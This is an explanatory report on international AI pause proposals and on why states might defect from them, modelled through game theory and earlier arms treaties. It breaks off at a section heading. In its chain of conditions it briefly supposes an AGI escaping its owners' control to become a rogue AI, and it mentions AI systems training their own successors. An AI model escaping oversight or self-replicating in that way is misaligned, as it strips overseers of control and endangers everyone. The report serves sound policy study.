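# Unilateral AI Development After a Failed International Pause

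## What an AI pause is and the ways it can fail

An AI pause is an agreed halt to building more capable artificial intelligence systems, while existing systems stay in use. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus interview with two pause researchers, reports that more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter that month. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The much broader proposals of 2025 and 2026 are for agreements between states, with the United States and China at the centre, and most would last ten years or more.

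The obvious weakness of such an agreement is that somebody may keep developing AI. A lone project is the AI programme of the one actor that continues during a pause, whether or not that actor joined the agreement. Defection means breaking a pause, secretly or openly, while others keep to it. The fear is that a lone project will produce an unrestricted AGI, meaning one built without safety testing, outside review or limits on its use.

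Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Leading companies are trying to build it. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes their stated goal as AI general enough to do anything a human can, from theoretical physics to handling social situations. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants a halt to AGI development. Superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In most forecasts it follows soon after AGI, because an AGI could do AI research and help build its successor.

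The term "super intelligence" has recently acquired another meaning. The White House said in September 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An American official who talks about super intelligence may therefore mean any AI.

### Training, use and compute

Developers train a model by having computers run through enormous amounts of data and practice tasks, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Using the finished model is called inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged. A pause applies to training. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT exactly as they do today.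 AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that, as a blunt stopgap, the government could enforce a pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Frontier models take a lot of compute to train. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model of September 2026, probably took four to six months of training on more than 100,000 chips, at a site larger than Central Park.

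Pause proposals target large training runs partly because these produce the strongest models, and partly because they need hardware that inspectors can check. A hundred thousand chips are much harder to hide than code, and they come from a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes a regime in which states prohibit training above a set amount of compute, gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip, and restrict research that would let smaller runs match the results of larger ones.

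That last item is included because the limit can become less effective over time. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a limit that is safe in one year may be too generous five years later. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post that introduces a study of enforcement methods, raises the possibility that every policy of this kind has a breakdown point, a training run size below which governments can no longer detect runs.

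Governments would also have more to police if a pause began after dangerous models already existed. Somebody could use one to design a biological weapon or do AI research without training anything. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would therefore have to monitor inference as well as training.

### Three designs

In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published the most complete treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, and would leave today's applications alone. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP, and would ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP and all training above 10²⁴ FLOP. These limits are low enough that a member state could not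 lawfully repeat the training of GPT-4, a 2023 model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. About 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training and chips. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by unanimity. A technical body under it would update the limits, monitor even fairly small clusters of chips and investigate suspected breaches. Other countries would join later.

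In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario of what they think governments should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes their call for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of new chips, track down nearly all the old ones, and move everything into data centres that both can audit. Training then continues under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. The pause comes only in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the most gifted humans. Those systems then work under guard on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to want what its makers intend, and superintelligence arrives around 2040.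 A defector from this plan would start much closer to superintelligence than a defector from MIRI's treaty, because the pause holds everyone at a far higher level of capability.

Under a "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed it in a working paper in early October 2026. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and coauthor, told Nautilus that such chips restrict operations that training depends on, and that manufacturers could even build them to run only approved models. The restrictions would also stop an AI from training its successor. Governments would register older chips and phase them out as the new ones arrived. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three of the researchers,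 says such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. It also says the pause could go wrong if governments grow impatient, the census of existing chips is incomplete, or AI companies become protected monopolies once nobody may train a rival model.

### Four ways a pause can fail

A country may never join, and how much this matters depends almost entirely on which country it is. Alexander thinks no state apart from the United States and China can do much with AI at present. If he is right, a small non-member is a minor problem that the two large powers can manage by controlling who gets chips. Fithian told Nautilus that if either power stayed out and openly kept scaling up, the rest could slow it down a lot, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing one with it. The hardwired-pause paper studies only the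 case where both powers want to stop, provided each can check on the other. MIRI's draft requires members to assist reasonable measures to enforce the ban on outsiders, or at least not to get in the way, but does not oblige them to enforce it themselves. All three designs assume that the United States and China both sign.

A member may also cheat by letting inspectors in while secretly keeping some chips back. Plan A assumes that each side hides as many chips as it can, about 1.5 percent of the existing stock, and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. It estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The Mint article is similarly unworried about small violations. It acknowledges that someone training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect, but says that going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands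 of chips for months or years, and the cheater would have to disguise their use as ordinary inference. Both arguments depend on training continuing to require a lot of computing power. The Mint article also says that hiding gets easier as algorithms improve, so the danger from a secret programme grows the longer the pause lasts.

Open withdrawal gives more warning. MIRI's draft lets a member leave after twelve months' notice. During that time the other parties may act to ensure that the departing member does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence, and it must cooperate. A government that leaves in order to build superintelligence seems to have little reason to do so, so the clause probably works best when a government leaves for another reason, such as cost or domestic politics. Alexander regards collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly. He cites New START, the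 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years.

Finally, a pause can end before anybody has solved the safety problem, even if everyone keeps their promises. The agreement may have a fixed term, or advances in technology may make it unworkable. Alexander argues that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, no agreement between distrustful states can work, because anyone might be hiding a few suitable machines. He adds that governments might want to end a pause even while it still works, because the longer it lasts, the longer the world stays exposed to other dangers that advanced AI might help with, such as pandemics and nuclear war. When a pause expires, many developers start again at once, so the result is more like the old race than a lone project.

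### The scenario as a chain of conditions

A lone project leads to catastrophe only if a series of things all go wrong:

1. A pause is in force.
2. Someone defects, or carries on from outside the agreement.
3. The project has enough chips, electricity, skilled people and time.
4. Other countries do not find it, or they find it and fail to stop it.
5. It reaches AGI.
6. Its owners misuse the AGI, or the AGI escapes their control and becomes a rogue AI, one that acts against human interests and answers to nobody.
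7. Nobody can contain it.

The probability of the whole is the product of the parts, where each part is the chance that a condition holds given that all the earlier ones do:

P(catastrophe by this route) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(7 | 1, …, 6)

A long chain can easily fail even when each link is likely to hold. If each of the seven had a probability of 0.8, the product would be 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent. At 0.5 each, it would be under 1 percent. These probabilities are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

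These probabilities are related, though, so it would be a mistake to estimate each one separately and multiply them. Nearly all of them depend on who defects. A superpower that leaves the pause already has the chips, is hard to stop, and starts from a strong position in research, so conditions 3, 4 and 5 may all be likely for a superpower but unlikely for a small company in hiding. The probabilities also depend on how advanced AI is when the pause begins, because a pause that freezes AI just short of AGI leaves the lone project with little progress left to make. The product also excludes every other way disaster could happen, including without any pause. The sections below discuss the conditions in order.

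### The situation in December 2026

Condition 1 does not hold, because no international pause exists. Nautilus reports that the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Companies have, however, interrupted some of their own work. OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks after it found that Astra was extremely good at hacking, and Rodriguez credits the company for an expensive decision. She also reports that the safety testers then told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, the news agency ANI reported that month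 in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Demands for more have grown since. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argued in a series of public lectures that the world should probably slow down now. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

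Governments are talking, but about narrower subjects. Trump and Xi agreed in May to open an official dialogue on AI, after what *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) describes as a two-year freeze in direct contact on AI safety. In September they added a system for alerting each other to serious incidents, but Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue also covers methods for testing models before release, but it contains no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese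 account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The main result on AI was an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. After returning from Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

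## Why each country gains from a pause and is tempted to break it

A government may prefer that every country pause rather than race, yet still gain by continuing development if the others stop. It then has good reason both to sign a pause agreement and to break it. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps mainly by showing which facts would change whether a government gains by continuing while others pause.

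### A game with four outcomes

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, a leader and a follower a few months behind. Each chooses, without seeing the other's choice, either to pause or to advance its AI programme. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | C, C | S, T |
| Leader advances | T, S | R, R |

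A country's payoff is C if both countries pause and R if both race. It is T if the country breaks out, meaning that it advances and the other side never responds, and S if it waits while its rival advances.

| Payoff | Formula | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| C, mutual pause | (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| T, unanswered breakout | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| R, mutual race | (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
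| S, waiting while the rival advances | (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Y is the value a country puts on surviving, regardless of who controls advanced AI. Z is the extra value of strategic control, and χ is the share of that control a country can expect when neither side has broken away. The two countries' shares add to 1. Active development costs c, and pausing costs a smaller amount, d. The chance of catastrophe is p₀ when nobody advances, p₁ when one country does and p₂ when both do. A catastrophe destroys Y and Z for both countries, whoever caused it, and neither recovers its costs.

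For the baseline, Gan gives both countries Y = 1, Z = 4, χ = ½, c = 0.8 and d = 0.2, and sets the three risks at 10, 20 and 40 percent. All of these values are illustrative, and no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z in particular. The argument depends on the order of the four payoffs, which other inputs can change.

With these inputs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of the difference and saved development costs for the other 0.6, so both countries have an interest in an agreement. But if the leader pauses, the follower gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the leader advances, the follower gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Advancing is therefore the follower's better choice whatever the leader does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. The leader faces the same payoffs, so both advance and each gets 1.0.

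This is a prisoner's dilemma, and signing a treaty doesn't change any of the four payoffs. Monitoring helps in Gan's model because a country that expects the other side to discover its secret programme and resume development can no longer count on the 3.2 payoff for cheating. The amount of monitoring needed depends on how quickly a cheater could catch up.

### More danger, less temptation

The baseline gives a country that breaks out alone a four in five chance of avoiding catastrophe. Raise the danger and the temptation shrinks. With the other inputs unchanged, T falls below C when

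(1 − p₁) × 5 − 0.8 < 2.5, that is, when p₁ > 0.34.

Once the risk of a lone advance exceeds 34 percent, a country does better by pausing if its rival has paused, but still does better by racing if its rival races. Gan does not calculate this threshold, but it follows directly from the formulas. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, named after the story of two hunters who can catch a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to go after a hare does better by doing the same.

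The model assumes that a second racer can't make the world safer, so p₂, the risk from a mutual race, is never below p₁, the risk from a lone one. When p₁ rises above 40 percent, p₂ must therefore rise with it. In the table, the two rise together and everything else stays at the baseline.

| Risk if one advances / both advance | C | T | R | S | Best choice | Confidence in the rival's pause that makes pausing worthwhile |
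|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 40% (baseline) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Always advance | No level is enough |
| 40% / 40% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Do what the rival does | 67% |
| 50% / 50% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Do what the rival does | 33% |
| 60% / 60% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Do what the rival does | 13% |
| 80% / 80% | 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | Always pause | None |

The last column comes from comparing the average payoffs of pausing and advancing. If a country thinks its rival will pause with probability q, pausing yields qC + (1 − q)S on average, and advancing yields qT + (1 − q)R. At a risk of 40 percent, pausing is better only if q is above two thirds. A stag hunt just past the threshold is therefore still fragile, because moderate suspicion is enough to start a race that neither side wants. At 60 percent, a country would need to be almost sure of being cheated before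 it raced. Above 70 percent, it would pause even if its rival were racing, which also weakens any threat to restart development in response to cheating.

The game also depends on whether the risks from separate projects add up. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) considers players who each have a button that sets an AI to improving itself. Pressing gives the presser a benefit of 1, and the danger it creates lowers each side's payoff by r. If the dangers add up, r = ¾ gives a prisoner's dilemma: a single presser gains ¼, but when both press, each loses ½. With r = 1½, nobody has any reason to press. If two buttons are no more dangerous than one, r = 1½ gives a stag hunt, because pressing first is a mistake, but once the other side has pressed, pressing too brings the benefit without adding danger. According to the paper, the truth is probably somewhere in between. In Gan's baseline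 the risks add up, so the second country doubles the risk. That would fit two laboratories that could each lose control of a system independently. If the whole danger lay in the first superintelligence, whoever built it, a second racer would add risk mainly by making the first one hurry.

The 34 percent threshold also rises with the value of control, Z. If Z were 9 instead of 4, the threshold would be 44.5 percent. If Z were 2, it would be 20 percent, the same as the baseline risk, and there would be no temptation to break the pause. With equal shares and a 10 percent risk during the pause, the threshold never exceeds 55 percent, however valuable control is, because a mutual pause already leaves each country with half the control.

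The situation can also become a stag hunt if the pause is made more attractive, rather than the breakout less attractive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence and cooperation both limit the risks of AI development, and that cooperation may also reduce the danger of military escalation. In its payoff table, these benefits raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, above the payoff of racing alone.

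### A leader that stops and a follower that does not

In Gan's baseline the two countries have the same payoffs. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one of them start ahead. In this preprint, a country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, and a country that wins after pausing has none, but pausing costs speed. K stands here for the cost of losing control, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. A country should pause alongside a pausing rival if

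K ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and should pause even while the rival races if

K ≥ [sW ÷ (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

P is the country's chance of winning when both follow the same policy. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes all. A country that races has a safety level of s = 0.85. The boost from racing is B = (1 − s) ÷ σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology, including whether anyone can build superintelligence.

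For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 both pause. Doubling σ lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less attractive when neither country knows how far it must go to win.

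If the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning, it pauses even against a racing follower once K exceeds about 1.0. The follower keeps racing against a paused leader unless K exceeds about 3.7, because racing while the leader waits raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. When K is between these two values, the leader pauses and the follower races alone, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". This is the clearest case of a lone project, and it can happen even when the two governments have the same temperament, because the follower has less to lose by gambling.

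How far a real laggard would go is less clear. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races between states, a laggard holds off on using the technology until it catches up, if its rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that can sometimes keep a laggard out of the race. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. This gives the laggard something to lose by cheating, so the pact can hold without punishment.

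### The risk that the defector believes in

A government decides based on the risk it perceives, which may differ from the true risk. Suppose a lone advance carries a 60 percent chance of catastrophe, but the government puts it at 15 percent. It calculates that a breakout is worth 0.85 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.45, well above the 2.5 it gets from the pause, so it breaks out. Its actual expected payoff is 1.2, and its rival, which had no say in the decision, can expect 0.2. A pause can therefore fail even when breaking it leaves every country worse off, including the one that breaks it, and the actors with the lowest estimates of the danger are the most likely to break it first.

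Gan treats the risks in the game as the ones governments perceive. These risks are much milder than those in the paper's simulation of AI development, where a compliant 36-month pause carries a 2.3 percent risk of catastrophe and a race carries an 80 percent risk.

Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are moving in the right direction. They point to the 2023 open letter, which eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures, to the declaration on catastrophic AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and to the government AI safety institutes that followed. These are evidence of concern, but not of as much concern as the models require. The surveys behind their 15 percent figure found that between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. A government that took 10 or 15 percent as its own estimate would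 still be in Gan's prisoner's dilemma. Governments also give up far less by founding institutes and signing declarations than they would by going a decade without stronger AI. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests that his administration, at least, fears falling behind more than it fears a catastrophe.

A danger that builds up slowly is also easy to underrate. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose safe or unsafe development each round. Unsafe play pays more in every round whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players get 2 points each while two safe players get 1, so the danger isn't visible in any single round. But over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players can expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that accumulated risk wipes out everything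 they have won. Both playing unsafe is worse for them than both playing safe if p exceeds about 13 percent.

### How racers trade safety for speed

The risk of a race, treated so far as a fixed number, depends on how much care the racers take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety effort s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety effort, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

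A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Skill can add up to μ to a team's score, while dropping every precaution adds at most 1, so a larger μ makes skill matter more relative to corner-cutting.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster at full enmity and μ = 3, where skill matters a good deal more than recklessness:

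| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own | 0% | 40% |
| Only their own | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 30% | 54% |

In this model, adding teams always raises the risk if teams know no one's capability, not even their own, or if they know every team's. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters enough, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. Enmity between teams also raises the risk. When two teams know each other's capabilities, halving their enmity cuts the risk from 30 to 16 percent.

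Surprisingly, knowing a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to drop precautions, since saving a little time may decide the race. Without that knowledge, it can't tell whether cutting corners would change the outcome. This is a problem for a pause because each side learns from inspections how far the other has got. If the agreement then collapses, the countries resume the race knowing how close they are.

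Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that the result depends on an assumption. In the earlier model the higher score always wins. They add luck. If country i has a net performance of kᵢ, its capability minus its safety effort, then it wins with probability

e^(m·kᵢ) ÷ (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)).

The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a performance lead raises a country's chance of winning. A country with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time at m = 1 and 88 percent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

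Cutting corners gains a country little when luck matters, so less decisive races are usually safer. Openness about capability is also safer than secrecy unless decisiveness is high, above about m = 6 in the paper's main example. Below that level, openness helps because countries that find themselves far apart compete less hard. Emery-Xu and colleagues find this in the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about an arsenal they did not have, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Accurate information might have prevented much of that buildup. In the space race, openness intensified competition. Sputnik publicly demonstrated the capability of a rival that was only slightly ahead, and the Americans hurried their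 own satellite into orbit within four months.

How decisive a lead is also depends on how mature the technology is. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on all sides still published their results. Once the path to a bomb became clear, the work became secret, and the Americans pressed ahead despite a physicist's fear that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same pattern, a pause that begins just short of AGI is the worst kind to break, because little uncertainty remains and a small lead will probably decide who wins.

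A lone project fits these models only loosely. Its owners could be under just as much pressure to cut corners as competing teams, even though they would have no rival to beat and, by the models' logic, could take every precaution. Every month they spent on testing would give other countries another month to discover the project.

### When one winner can end the game

Rivals often cooperate because they expect to meet again. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, holds that sufficiently patient players can keep up cooperation by threatening to abandon it if anybody cheats. Write δ for the weight a country gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. If a cheater enjoys one good year and then faces a race for ever after, cooperation holds when

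δ ≥ (T − C) ÷ (T − R).

If Gan's baseline payoffs are yearly, the condition is δ ≥ 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.32, and almost any government is patient enough to meet it.

Some critics of a pause think this reasoning fails for AI. Deterrence between nuclear powers has lasted, they argue, because a country that cheats must still face the same rivals afterward. AI may have a level of capability beyond which the leading country improves faster than anyone else can, so its rivals give up and can no longer punish it for cheating. A country could also reach that level unseen. Doing so would be decisive in itself, while a nuclear weapon gives a decisive advantage only when it is used, which everyone would know within minutes. Each side knows that the other can reason this way, so each has grounds to break the agreement first. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, back to the present, and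 the agreement collapses.

The certainty that a game will end some day is harmless in itself. A constant chance each year that the game stops for outside reasons works just like a lower δ. The trouble comes when the cheater ends the game by winning it. Suppose that a breakout brings permanent victory with probability q and otherwise leads to a permanent race. With the same payoffs, cooperation now holds only if

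[δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × (1.5 − 2.2q) ≥ 0.7.

When q = 0, this reduces to the earlier condition. At q = 0.5, a country needs a δ of at least 0.64, which is still modest. Above q = 0.68, no amount of patience is enough. So the critics are right if a cheater can expect to win for good more than about two-thirds of the time. Otherwise, the prospect of failure can still deter a country from cheating.

Not every pause depends on repeated play. Gan's game has a single round, and the other side either detects and responds to a breakout within that round or never does. The objection defeats a pause that relies on reputation and goodwill, but it defeats one that relies on inspection only if inspectors can't tell forbidden research from permitted research in time. The critics argue that they can't, because secret work on capability can look just like safety research until it succeeds.

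Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, tries to prove that lasting cooperation is possible. The players are AI developers who choose in every period whether to share their knowledge, and the theorem sets three conditions:

- Shared knowledge is worth enough: β > γ + ξ/μ.
- Verification is affordable: θ ≤ μβ/δ.
- Punishment is credible: ξ ≥ λα/δ.

Here β is the rate at which sharing adds to common knowledge, and μ is the value of that knowledge. Private research adds to a developer's own capability at rate α, and each unit of that capability is worth λ. The boost that sharing gives to the sharer's own progress is γ, the security loss from rivals' progress is ξ, and the loss from being unverified is θ.

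The theorem proves less than it seems to, because its conditions already rule out any temptation to defect. Together, the first and third conditions require μβ to be larger than λα, and in Young's proof μβ is the payoff of cooperating and λα the payoff of defecting. The proof also assumes that everyone sees every breach, although the model's audits catch only 80 percent of them. And a pause shuts off much of the shared progress that makes cooperation attractive in this game, unless joint safety research can take its place. The sensible point that remains is that cooperation is easier to keep when members get something from it that outsiders don't.

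A better answer to the critics is that a defector who loses control of its AI loses along with everybody else. Their argument treats defecting in the last round as a sure gain, when it could also destroy the defector. In Gan's baseline, the gamble isn't worth taking when p₁ is above 34 percent. A country that believes this has no reason to defect in the last round, so the unravelling never starts.

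Some critics accept that the danger is grave but argue that uncertainty favours racing. They apply the minimax regret rule, under which a country that can't put odds on the possibilities chooses the action whose worst possible regret is smallest. They say a country should race because it would enormously regret pausing if its rival raced and won. This holds only if the calculation leaves out the regret of having caused a catastrophe. Suppose a country knows only that the risk is between 20 and 60 percent, and is the same whether one country races or two. By Gan's formulas, its greatest possible regret is 1.0 if it pauses (when the risk is 20 percent and the rival races) and 1.3 if it races (when the risk is 60 percent and the rival pauses). Under the rule, it should therefore pause. It should race only if it can rule out risks above 54 percent.

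This reply gets weaker as a pause succeeds, because a pause is meant to make advanced AI safer, and safer AI is more tempting to build alone. In Gan's simulation, a year of safety research multiplies the danger at every later stage by about 0.36. This would reduce the risk of catastrophe from a lone advance from 50 percent to about 22 percent. The threshold below which advancing alone is worthwhile also falls, because the pause has become safer too, but only to about 30 percent. The stag hunt therefore turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, and the temptation is strongest towards the end of the pause, when the parties most need to agree on how to restart.

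Fear of catastrophe also deters countries much less once one of them has started. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies countries already in a race for AGI in which the winner takes nearly everything. Because a disaster would hit both sides equally, the harm appears in both players' payoffs and cancels out when each decides whether to go first. A larger disaster therefore doesn't make racing less likely. It only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of cases in which rational players race even though they expect to lose by it.

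Gan's formulas contain the same effect. If a second racer adds no risk (p₁ = p₂ = p), the gain from joining a race that the rival has already begun is

R − S = (1 − p)χZ − (c − d).

Y, the value of survival, has dropped out, so a country that values survival a thousand times as highly makes the same choice. Y still matters to a country deciding whether to break a working pause, because pausing can keep the risk down to p₀. Tan makes a similar distinction in response to a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. That model describes countries that have not yet begun to race.

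Shared danger can thus deter a country from breaking the pause first but not from following a rival that has already broken it. It also fails to deter a country that only suspects its rival of cheating. At a 40 percent risk, a government that sees a 50 percent chance that its rival is complying will race, even though it would prefer the pause and the rival may have kept its word.

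## Who would break a pause, and what earlier treaties show

Four kinds of actor could keep building AI while others pause: a state that never joined, a government that cheats from inside the agreement, a company, and a criminal group. They have different motives and very different means. Earlier agreements on weapons, chemicals and gene editing give some idea of how each might behave and how long it might take others to notice.

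### States outside the agreement

A state that stays out of a pause breaks no promise by continuing to develop AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, never bound India or Pakistan, and both tested bombs in 1998 (Brookings, 2016). France likewise had no part in the moratorium on nuclear testing that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began in November 1958, and it exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

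A government might stay out of an AI pause because it thinks the danger is exaggerated, or because it sees a chance to overtake countries that were ahead. Having few chips and depending on trade with the United States or China holds most of these governments back. In 2025 MIRI estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

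Non-members can also weaken a pause without building anything dangerous. MIRI thinks the movement of researchers would make every other problem worse. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a country outside the agreement would gain a lot if even a handful moved there. Members could secretly send forbidden research to places abroad where inspectors can't go. Firms outside would have no compliance costs and could undercut firms inside, which would then lobby their governments against joining. Members would also have to pay to monitor every non-member, which might deter small countries from joining. Over many years, research outside could make chips and algorithms efficient enough to erode the members' advantage in computing power.

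MIRI proposes making membership worthwhile. Members would get time on the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with technology and the cost of monitoring. Non-members would lose access to the coalition's chips and chipmaking equipment. Because chips wear out and become obsolete, a country that could not buy new ones would slowly fall behind. Members would also ban imports of AI services developed in non-member countries, and would impose sanctions and visa bans if these measures failed.

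The draft's "do-not-assist" duties would also require members to make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, teach, publish or equip banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who emigrated to continue the work would risk arrest. Whistleblowers would get protection and asylum, and the coalition would fund safer jobs for former AI developers, partly to make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. The job funding has a precedent in the cooperative projects that the United States paid for after the Soviet Union collapsed, to stop Soviet expertise in biological weapons from spreading. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002), American participants said the personal relationships might matter a great deal.

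These measures would probably work on a country that has to import its computing power. A country with plenty of its own chips has less to lose, so MIRI considers it vital to bring chip-rich countries in early. The duties on individuals look harder to enforce because they need courts willing to prosecute, and a ban on publishing research would almost certainly face a constitutional challenge in the United States.

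### Cheating from inside

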